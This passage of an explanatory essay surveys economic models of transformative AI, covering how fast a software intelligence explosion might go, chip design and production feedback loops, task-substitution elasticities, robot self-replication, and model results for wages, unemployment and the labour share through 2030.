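How far a software intelligence explosion would go depends partly on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined that limit with two other uncertain inputs, how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over completely and the returns to software research. They estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year.

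A simplified version shows how the inputs interact. One year of progress here means a tripling of software efficiency, roughly the yearly gain before AI did much of the research. With λ at 1 and no nearby limits, the research equation gives the following amounts of progress in the first year.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 3 years | 4.4 years |
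| 10 times | 3.7 years | 10 years | up to the limits within 7 months |

An initial tenfold speed-up fits more than three years of progress into one, even when r is 0.7 and research is slowing down. So a 60% chance of that much progress doesn't mean a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating. Scarce computing power would limit the initial speed-up in the table. If σ between researchers and computing power were 0.71 and γ one-half, that speed-up could never reach ten, however many AI researchers a company ran.

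How far software is from its limits matters most when progress is fast. If software could become only a thousand times more efficient, about six years of progress at the old pace would remain. A company in the middle column of the second row would make that progress in less than eight months. If software could become a million times more efficient, reaching the limit would take twice as long.

This distance is also the input with the weakest evidence. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and had others review their guesses. In a later online discussion, one of the two researchers accepted that their range was much too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

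### Better chips and more of them

If a shortage of computing power slows software progress, AI could still help increase the supply. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought describe two further feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

The estimated chance that each loop would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating does not account for regulation or anything else people might do to slow AI down.

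| Loop | Alone | Together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip design | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

For chip design, they started with an r of about 5, the same kind of figure that gives hardware its large weight in the network model. They assumed that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to about 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6. They then cut it to about 4 because progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and somewhat further because many experts believe current chips are approaching fundamental limits.

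In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, so r starts at about 1, and improving the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The combined probabilities are higher because the r values of the loops add up, as in the network model. They are still lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For example, all three would be weaker if more intelligence helped research very little. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the three was strong enough alone would be 96.5%.

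The feedback loops most likely to accelerate progress are also the slowest, because each round needs new chips or new factories. Ord suggests that designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing circuits onto chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten these times, but until it did, the world would have much longer to react to an explosion that depended on hardware than to one in software alone.

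### How fast computing power is growing

Computing power is growing quickly even without these loops. According to Epoch AI, the amount that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. The figures don't yet include Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin.

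According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the additions. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate, and the stock's doubling time will lengthen from seven months to nine. The network model's simulations would then produce a slower acceleration.

Counting raw computing power understates how many AI researchers the chips can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

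Better chips and more chips both contribute to the growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs than in the quarter before, and their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip must therefore have been about 20% more powerful.

The leading AI companies have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power itself grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, because each dollar and each watt also provided more of it.

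The ceilings in the first table can rise as a company gets more computing power. If its computing power quadruples every year, the most research that unlimited AI researchers could do would also quadruple every year, unless the experiments must be near-frontier and the largest models grow just as fast. But the leading companies can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they hold most of those chips, their computing power can grow no faster than chipmakers can expand the total supply.

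## Whether automation can outpace the tasks left to people

More chips and better software would create many AI workers, but how much they add to the wider economy depends on the tasks they still can't do. Jones and Tonetti find slow growth in a model that centers on these weak links, which are absent from the baseline behind Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold.

When σ is below one, AI workers become less valuable as their number grows, because more of them work on the same tasks while the number of people doing the other tasks stays the same. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". In their extended model, automating new tasks fast enough offsets it.

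### How fast is fast enough

The task formula from the first section gives a required speed. Let M be the number of AI workers, L the number of people, and f the share of tasks that AI performs. In a competitive economy, AI's weight in output equals its share of spending on tasks, and

AI's weight / people's weight = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (M/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

The first factor rises as AI takes over more tasks, and the second falls as AI workers become abundant. They cancel out, and AI keeps its weight, if

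growth of f/(1−f) = (1−σ) × growth of M/L

At σ = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the baseline needs no further automation. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of AI tasks to human tasks has to grow half as fast as the AI workforce. The table below starts with AI performing 20% of tasks and shows the share it has to perform later to keep a weight of 20%.

| AI workforce | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
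| 1 (start) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 28% | 44% | 56% |
| 100 | 39% | 71% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 89% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 96% | 99.4% |

Automation at this pace is enough to restore the original condition, but it is more than growth strictly needs. Handing a task to machines that are already abundant also raises output directly. Once only the human tasks limit output, cutting them by 1% raises effective labour, the combined work of people and AI, by 1/(1−σ)%. In the baseline, the acceleration continues if effective labour grows at least 13.3% as fast as the AI workforce. To match that, the fraction of tasks left to people has to shrink at a rate of

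0.133 × (1−σ) × growth rate of the AI workforce

Capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the AI workforce grew that fast, machines would have to take over about 10% of the tasks left to people each year at σ = 0.5, or 13% at σ = 0.3. Since 1950, they have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks in US business each year. The rate was 4.2% in computer manufacturing, the fastest sector Jones and Tonetti studied. If the AI workforce only doubled each year, the required rate would be 4.5% at σ = 0.5 and about 6% at σ = 0.3, so the whole economy would still have to automate somewhat faster than the computer industry did.

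The required pace of automation also rises as growth speeds up. If machines took over a steady 10% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would settle at a constant rate instead of accelerating. That rate could still be high, with effective labour growing by up to 23% a year at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 0.3.

### If one task in twenty never goes

If some essential tasks always need people, those tasks will eventually limit growth, however fast the others are automated. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this limit matters less than it seems, because people whose other tasks are automated can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that the last tasks would also be automated by then.

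In Charles Jones's chain of twenty links, making nineteen infinitely strong multiplies output by only 3.6 when σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, is 0.3. This is compatible with Binder's figure because the two rest on different assumptions. Jones leaves the last link unchanged, while Binder puts twenty times as many people on it but assumes that no task can make up for another (σ = 0). With twenty times as many people on the last link and σ at 0.3, output would rise about 72-fold (3.6 × 20).

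Most of the difference therefore depends on whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. An accountant can't rewire a building next month, but may be able to in three years, or sooner with instructions from an AI system. There is a limit, but an economy could grow enormously before reaching it.

### Estimates of σ from older machines

Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 matches the average estimate for capital and labour in a review of many studies, but two recent papers found higher values, 0.5 to 0.7 in one and 0.4 to 0.5 in the other. The σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates for capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, so capital replaces labour more easily than it would if the division of tasks stayed fixed.

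*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimated how spending in nine industries across twelve rich countries responded to prices between 1998 and 2019. It found an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When it separated four inputs, every elasticity was between 0.38 and 0.89. The study left out the software industry, where substitution might look different.

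The estimate most specific to AI comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026). It treats AI chips as a separate kind of capital and estimates an elasticity of 0.89 between those chips and a combination of skilled workers and equipment. At that value, the bottleneck would be mild.

| Source | What replaces what | σ | AI share needed after a tenfold rise in AI workers |
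|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | one task for another (assumed) | 0.3 | 56% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | capital for labour | 0.54 | 42% |
| GATE | one task for another (default) | 0.61 | 38% |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | AI chips for skilled workers and equipment | 0.89 | 24% |
| Whitfill and Wu, first version | computing power for researchers | 2.58 | no increase |

The last column again starts from 20% and assumes that each figure also holds between tasks, which none of these studies measured directly. Bontadini and colleagues explain that this is hard to measure because data on total spending reflect both how easily machines replace people within a task and how easily one task makes up for another. For example, filming a dance show takes dancers and software, and a company may be able to replace programmers with software completely while still needing dancers.

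The economist Thomas Piketty prominently rejected the common view that capital and labour are complements, arguing that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give several reasons to think he was wrong about the past. A survey of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies robustly finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Countries with more capital per worker also tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. Finally, inventors mostly try to save labour, but if capital easily replaced labour, they would concentrate on improving capital. For example, if an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better.

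Trammell and Patel nonetheless expect Piketty to be right about the future. Extra hammers add little without more workers to use them, but robots can use the hammers themselves. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* also accepts that past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below one, but finds it plausible that capital will easily substitute for labor once robots can do enough of what workers do.

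The older data also cover a narrow range of conditions. In the second half of Bontadini and colleagues' sample, the price of using computers, communications equipment and software fell by just 0.6% a year. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI chips of a given quality got about 27% cheaper each year between 2013 and 2024. When Bontadini and colleagues simulated a fall of 10% a year, spending on digital capital shrank to nothing within thirty years. They warn that the estimates can't capture a change in how firms combine tasks, and that AI could push the elasticities above one.

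Past estimates help predict what happens while essential human tasks remain, and they support an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) well below one. They are little help in predicting how long those tasks will remain. If machines could do everything, σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

### Fast automation in GATE

Potlogea and Ho think economists overrate bottlenecks, because growth in GATE passes 20% with only 30% of tasks automated.

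A rough calculation explains much of this. With unlimited AI labour, automating 30% of tasks can raise effective labour at most about 2.5-fold if σ is 0.61, and about 1.7-fold if σ is 0.3. The effect on annual growth depends on how long the increase takes.

| Time taken to automate 30% of tasks | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.3 | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | 20% |
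| 10 years | 5% | 9% |
| 30 years | 1.7% | 3% |

These are upper limits, and they allow time for investment in other equipment to catch up. Halving σ roughly halves the extra growth, but taking thirty years instead of five cuts it to less than a sixth. Potlogea and Ho are right that bottlenecks between tasks do not rule out very fast growth.

Potlogea and Ho's model is much less convincing about speed, since it assumes enormous investment and instant adoption. Its automation percentages cover the tasks that AI can do, not those that firms have handed over to it. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out market power. A company that dominates AI might keep prices high and sell less digital labour.

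They worry that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks may just be forcing the model to give the answer they want. That concern is reasonable when the limits are arbitrary, but slow adoption is different because economists can measure it.

### What Coey would add to the weak-links model

An early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper put output in 2040 only 4% above where it would be without any acceleration. Coey says results like this are unlikely to change AI optimists' minds, because the model has "nothing particularly 'AI'" about it. A growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. The model extends the pattern of seven decades of automation into the future, while optimists think the last few years have shown that this pattern is ending.

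In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey suggests, among other changes, letting companies aim their research at the bottlenecks, as real companies would, because a breakthrough there would be worth most. This is a good point, but companies had the same incentive after 1950, and the 1.7% automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. Faster automation therefore requires research on bottlenecks to become more productive, not just more attractive.

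Because the model has a single stock of ideas, AI research also cannot speed itself up separately from other research. The later network model of Davidson and colleagues includes this possibility.

Another suggestion is to add digital workers, which firms could accumulate by investing. This would change little in Jones and Tonetti's model unless digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't, because machines in the model already replace people perfectly at any task they can do.

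Coey's point about joint work may be the hardest to answer. Jones and Tonetti assign each task either to a person or to a machine. When a computer helps an architect, they count this as the computer doing one task better while the architect does another just as before. If AI makes people much better at the bottleneck tasks, the assumed improvement of 0.5% a year in people's performance is too low. If some tasks always need people, raising that rate to 3% would raise eventual growth from 0.5% to 3%. The historical estimates can't settle this, because they rest on the assumption that each task is done by either a person or a machine.

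AI might also change how research works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. In that case, estimates from old data would understate the returns to research. Coey says anecdotes of this are accumulating, but that it is still early. Coey also concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

### Robots that build robots

Many of the tasks that AI can't yet do are physical. If AI took them over, machines could build the factories that make more machines, and output could grow without more workers. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. In the first, people do the manual work under the direction of AI. In the second, autonomous machines build copies of themselves. In the third, manufacturing can position individual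 atoms precisely.

The first phase needs no general-purpose robots, but the number of people available for physical work still limits it. In the second phase, adding robots can expand the physical workforce. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software.

Binder estimated how fast an economy in the second phase could grow with existing technology. The estimate started from US statistics on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder replaced all human labour in the model with robots and computer chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand.

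| Case | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, methods of 2017 | about 1 year | about 100% |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 52% |
| No fossil fuels | nearly 2 years | more than 41% |

Construction delays raise the first figure, but it stays well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes it, because they are a small part of what the economy produces. The speed comes mainly from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. An economy that needed no workers could put far more into new factories.

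*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the price and earnings of a robot. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and earns 200% of its price each year pays for itself in about six months. If its owner spends all the income on more robots, the number of robots doubles within months, and outside investment could make it grow faster.

Estimates for the third phase are much more speculative. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to biology, where duckweed can double its mass in less than two days and one species of bacterium doubles in less than ten minutes. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone can build a machine that copies itself that fast and also does useful industrial work.

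### Energy, minerals and rules

Starting from today's factories would be slower. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time, because the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery.

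Minerals look like a weak limit. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but climate damage would limit their use. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace these fuels, but growth would then be slower, as the table shows.

Binder takes regulation more seriously than Erdil and Besiroglu do, but agrees that only worldwide limits could stop the build-out. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead over one that banned the robots would produce four times as much. But competition between countries could also lead governments to restrict exports of chips and machine tools, which would slow most countries even if it didn't slow the leader.

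Weak links in services would not necessarily stop this kind of growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports, neither of which a robot factory needs. Rewiring a renovated building is a harder case because an expanding industry would need electricians. But companies could design new factories that robots can wire.

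Binder measures physical output and deliberately does not convert it into GDP. Suppose people spend half their income on physical goods and half on services that only people can provide, with σ at 0.5. If physical goods became unlimited and services stayed the same, real income would only double, according to the formula from the weak-links section. Factories and armies could therefore grow explosively while GDP didn't, so the two camps may partly be forecasting different things.

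### Robots and adoption so far

All of this assumes AI that can do essentially any human job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. For decades, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. Binder concludes that the missing part is control, not hardware, and that AI will supply it.

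That argument is plausible for machines that an expert operates slowly in a prepared place. It is less certain for cheap robots working all day on cluttered building sites. Remote-controlled surgery shows that a machine can be precise, but not that it can be cheap and sturdy.

Price is no longer the main obstacle to using humanoid robots. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to charge $20,000 for a full-sized one. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that does the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Even at forty hours a week, it would do so in about six months. If firms aren't buying millions of these robots, it is probably because the robots can't yet do the jobs.

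Business adoption of AI also looks uneven. Bontadini and colleagues found that the share of US business income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. In other industries, the share going to digital capital rose only modestly. Official figures understate how much digital capital those industries use, because they treat payments for cloud services as running costs. Counting those payments as income to digital capital narrows the gap appreciably, though the data don't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

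The stock of AI chips has grown far faster. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that it rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, after adjusting for quality and inflation. That was less than 5% of the value of buildings and other structures, and they put AI's weight in production at about 2.4%. Their estimates are consistent with AI growing quickly from a small base, though their measure is not directly comparable with the 13% threshold.

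Binder notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, but people can use a chatbot without handing over a job to it. None of this evidence suggests that machines are already taking over 10% of the remaining human tasks each year across the economy, especially not the physical ones.

AI's share of spending outside the software industry would be a useful early sign. If that share falls as AI gets cheaper, as the share for information technology did after 2000, weak links are limiting AI's value. If it rises instead, AI is either replacing people easily or taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for the weak links. Either would favour an acceleration, although a temporary investment boom or high profits at a few AI companies could also raise the share.

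For physical work, the most useful measure would be the number of people needed to make each robot. Binder's feedback loop would be starting to work if robot production doubled every year for several years while the factories and their suppliers employed no more people. The loop would still depend on people if doubling production required twice as many workers.

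## What the models say about jobs, wages and the labour share

Fast growth can come with rising wages or falling ones. Two numbers determine which:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Wages rise as long as output per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks. In the first section's example with σ at 2, a thousandfold increase in capital raised output 176-fold and cut the labour share from 60% to about 5%, but wages still rose to about 13 times their original level. If output per worker had doubled while the labour share fell from 60% to 20%, wages would have dropped by a third.

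Ten years of 10% growth raises output per worker 2.6-fold, so the labour share would have to drop below 23% before workers earned less than at the start. At 2% growth, it would only have to drop below 49%. A falling labour share means that a larger share of income is going to the owners of capital, but workers may still be getting richer.

### Robots as immigrants

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Suppose production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once firms have built equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group because they can specialise in what the newcomers do less well. Workers in the occupations where the newcomers are strongest can still end up worse off, especially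 if they can't learn the skills needed for better-paid jobs.

Natural resources can overturn this result because nobody can double them. As robots multiply, each worker, human or robot, has less land and fewer minerals to work with. In a version of the model where only machines improve, wages keep rising only if σ between capital and labour is below 1 divided by the resources' share of income. If that share is 5%, σ has to be below 20, which is an easy condition to meet. If the share were 20%, σ would have to be below 5.

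Machines that are perfect substitutes for people fail this test however small the resource share is, so wages fall. If technology improves people and machines equally, wages level off instead. Wages could level off even in the earlier example with land, where output grew by 24% a year.

Better robots can also lower wages by drawing capital away from the equipment people use. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with two sectors, one that uses only robots and one where people work with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move capital into the robot sector until both sectors pay the same return. If equipment has a weight of 0.4 in the human sector, doubling the robots' productivity cuts wages by 37%. Wages avoid falling only if technology in the human sector improves at least two-thirds as fast as the robots do.

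The "relational" goods that Moll and Imas describe might keep some human work in demand. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most uses, but economic theory can't predict how well the remaining human jobs would pay.

### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages change on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines take over more complex tasks as computing improves. Otherwise their model works like the first section's task model with σ below one.

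Early automation raises wages because it concentrates people on fewer tasks, where their work is scarce. Eventually so few tasks need people that some workers have to compete with machines on the automated ones, and from then on a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. This point comes when f/(1−f), the ratio of automated tasks to those that still need people, reaches the ratio of capital to labour.

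One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2. Their formula then gives these values:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 82% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen by 85%, while output has risen by another third. Wages can therefore collapse before full automation.

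More capital can reverse the fall in wages. If the economy had ten times as much capital while machines could still do only 91% of tasks, the wage would be 20 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulated four versions of that race.

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
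| All tasks within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| A burst, followed by a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

Growth is about ten times faster with full automation than in the first version, but wages do worse. In the last version, the burst of automation makes labour abundant, and wages recover only after investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which discusses the same simulations, stresses that automation that moves too quickly can lower wages even if it never reaches every task.

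Korinek and Suh also tried several changes to the model. Scarce minerals make the fall in wages worse and can end growth. Automated research raises both wages and the returns to capital. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing. Slowing automation also helps workers, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers may earn more and more while most people's work loses value.

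The size of the fall in wages is much less certain than the mechanism. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data can't show what a worker would earn alongside machines that can do everything. Two versions of the model can fit history equally well and imply very different final wages, depending on how much work a person is assumed to do compared with a machine. The 85% fall is an illustration of how suddenly wages could drop.

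### What it would cost to replace a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks where wages settle in the long run. In his model, AI eventually becomes able to do all valuable work, and computing power keeps growing.

If computers can do a worker's job, the worker can't earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, because an employer would otherwise switch to computers. That computing power has value because it could do other useful work.

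Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, moving goods and doing science, while supplementary work might include crafts and hospitality. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it will pay less than it would cost to replace the workers, because otherwise someone would automate it.

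Output grows in proportion to computing power while wages stay capped, so the labour share falls towards zero. The labour share can't exceed the workforce's share of total computing power, counting each worker as the computing power needed to replace them.

A rough calculation shows how soon this limit could matter. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, at 10^15 operations a second. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it could run enough virtual workers to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers in about five years. Labour could then receive at most half of all income, and less than 0.3% five years later. If replacing a person took 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, each point would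 come about six years later. All these dates assume that the necessary software already exists.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This guarantee is limited because Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power or other capital, so the workers in the zone need nothing that the AI economy uses. Real workers use buildings, machines and land, and would have to pay for them in competition with AI. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall by 85% from their peak and end up at 1. This still meets Restrepo's guarantee, because 1 is what a person could produce without any machines.

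Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

How workers reach this point depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can jump. People whose skills AI can't yet copy may earn large wage premiums for a while, then lose them all at once when AI can do the last of their tasks.

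### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a much shorter period, 2026 to 2030, in the United States. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's Economics team built the model. The paper's five economists include Charles Jones, whose work on weak links appears earlier, and Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Anthropic sells the kind of AI whose effects the paper studies, though the paper presents its views as the economists' own.

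The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group makes up 62% of employment and includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. The other group is everyone else, including construction workers and electricians. AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks. Tasks are complements, with σ = 0.5.

AI can either take over a task or help a person do it. Each scenario sets how much AI does of each by the start of 2030.

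| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

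The productivity calculation resembles Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by about 3.2%, which is labour's 60% share of income × 30% × 40% × a gain of 0.45. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57 and corresponds to the 57% in the table.

That gain has to go to workers or to the owners of capital:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital = productivity gain

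The rental price is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. If investors could instantly build all the machines that firms wanted, this price would stay the same and wages would rise by about 5.5%. But data centres and other equipment take time to build. In the model, a 1% higher rental price increases the supply of capital by 3%. Demand from AI raises the price by 4.6%, so wages rise by only about 1.9%.

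As in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital accumulation, the effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly capital responds. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% above its path without AI. It would be 9.2% below that path if a 1% higher price of capital increased its supply by only 1%, and 30% above it if capital adjusted fully.

### Losing a job and finding another

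Most of the cognitive workers whom AI displaces have to find non-cognitive work. In survey data from 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job made that move. In the model, the move gets harder as AI becomes more disruptive. For these workers, time spent looking for non-cognitive work is 17% as effective as time spent looking for cognitive work in the modest scenario, and 4% as effective in the extreme scenario.

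Wages for cognitive work also adjust slowly. Each year they move halfway to the level at which firms would employ all the displaced workers. Until wages reach that level, firms employ fewer people, first by not replacing those who quit and then, if necessary, by laying off others.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
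| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

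Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. Even the substantial one would be a striking change, since annual US growth peaked at 4.7% during the 1990s technology boom.

Non-cognitive workers do so well in the extreme scenario because their tasks have become the weak links that limit output. The economy produces much more and needs more of their work, but displaced cognitive workers are slow to move into these jobs. By 2030, about 13% of the labour force has left cognitive jobs, with about 5% moving into non-cognitive jobs and 8% becoming unemployed.

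The average wage covers only people with jobs, so it makes the extreme scenario look better for workers than it is. Output is 32% higher than without AI, but the labour share is about three-quarters of its old level, so total labour income hardly changes. Nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

Governments could in principle compensate cognitive workers for their losses. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the transfers would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, and would still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. Compensation could be much harder if AI were less productive. If the technology matched the substantial scenario, the disruption matched the extreme scenario and investment were slower, the transfers would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

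The extreme scenario's split between pay cuts and unemployment also depends on how fast wages are assumed to adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would fall 42% below their path, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages closed just a tenth of the gap each year, they would end up 2.8% above their path, with 24% unemployed. Economists don't agree on the right speed. Pay for people who keep their jobs changes slowly, while pay for new hires responds quickly.

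### What the model leaves out

Leaving out robotics matters most for the other group's 34% wage gain. If robots also took over building work and deliveries, labour for those jobs would no longer be scarce, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Robots are unlikely to do that by 2030, but the gain is a poor guide to wages after that. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

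The model also leaves out most of the feedback from research. A richer economy spends more on research, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Each scenario fixes AI progress in advance, so research makes people more productive but doesn't improve AI. The model therefore can't reproduce the acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' network of research sectors. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of AI's effect through research is probably too low.

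Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model calculates GDP without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy what the economy produces. Moll and Imas raised a similar doubt. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployed people would spend less and firms might then cut more jobs. The model also leaves out financial crises, policy changes and catastrophic risks.

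The model also assumes that anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, so a former accountant earns as much as an experienced electrician. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20% of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most. Nobody in the model gives up looking for work, but in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts how far labour force participation might fall.

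In the model, all workers within a group earn the same, which hides differences between jobs. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation's effect on pay depends on which parts of a job it removes. Automating the easy parts leaves a job that needs more expertise and pays better, while automating the expert parts lets more people do what is left, which lowers pay.

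### What 10,980 adults expect

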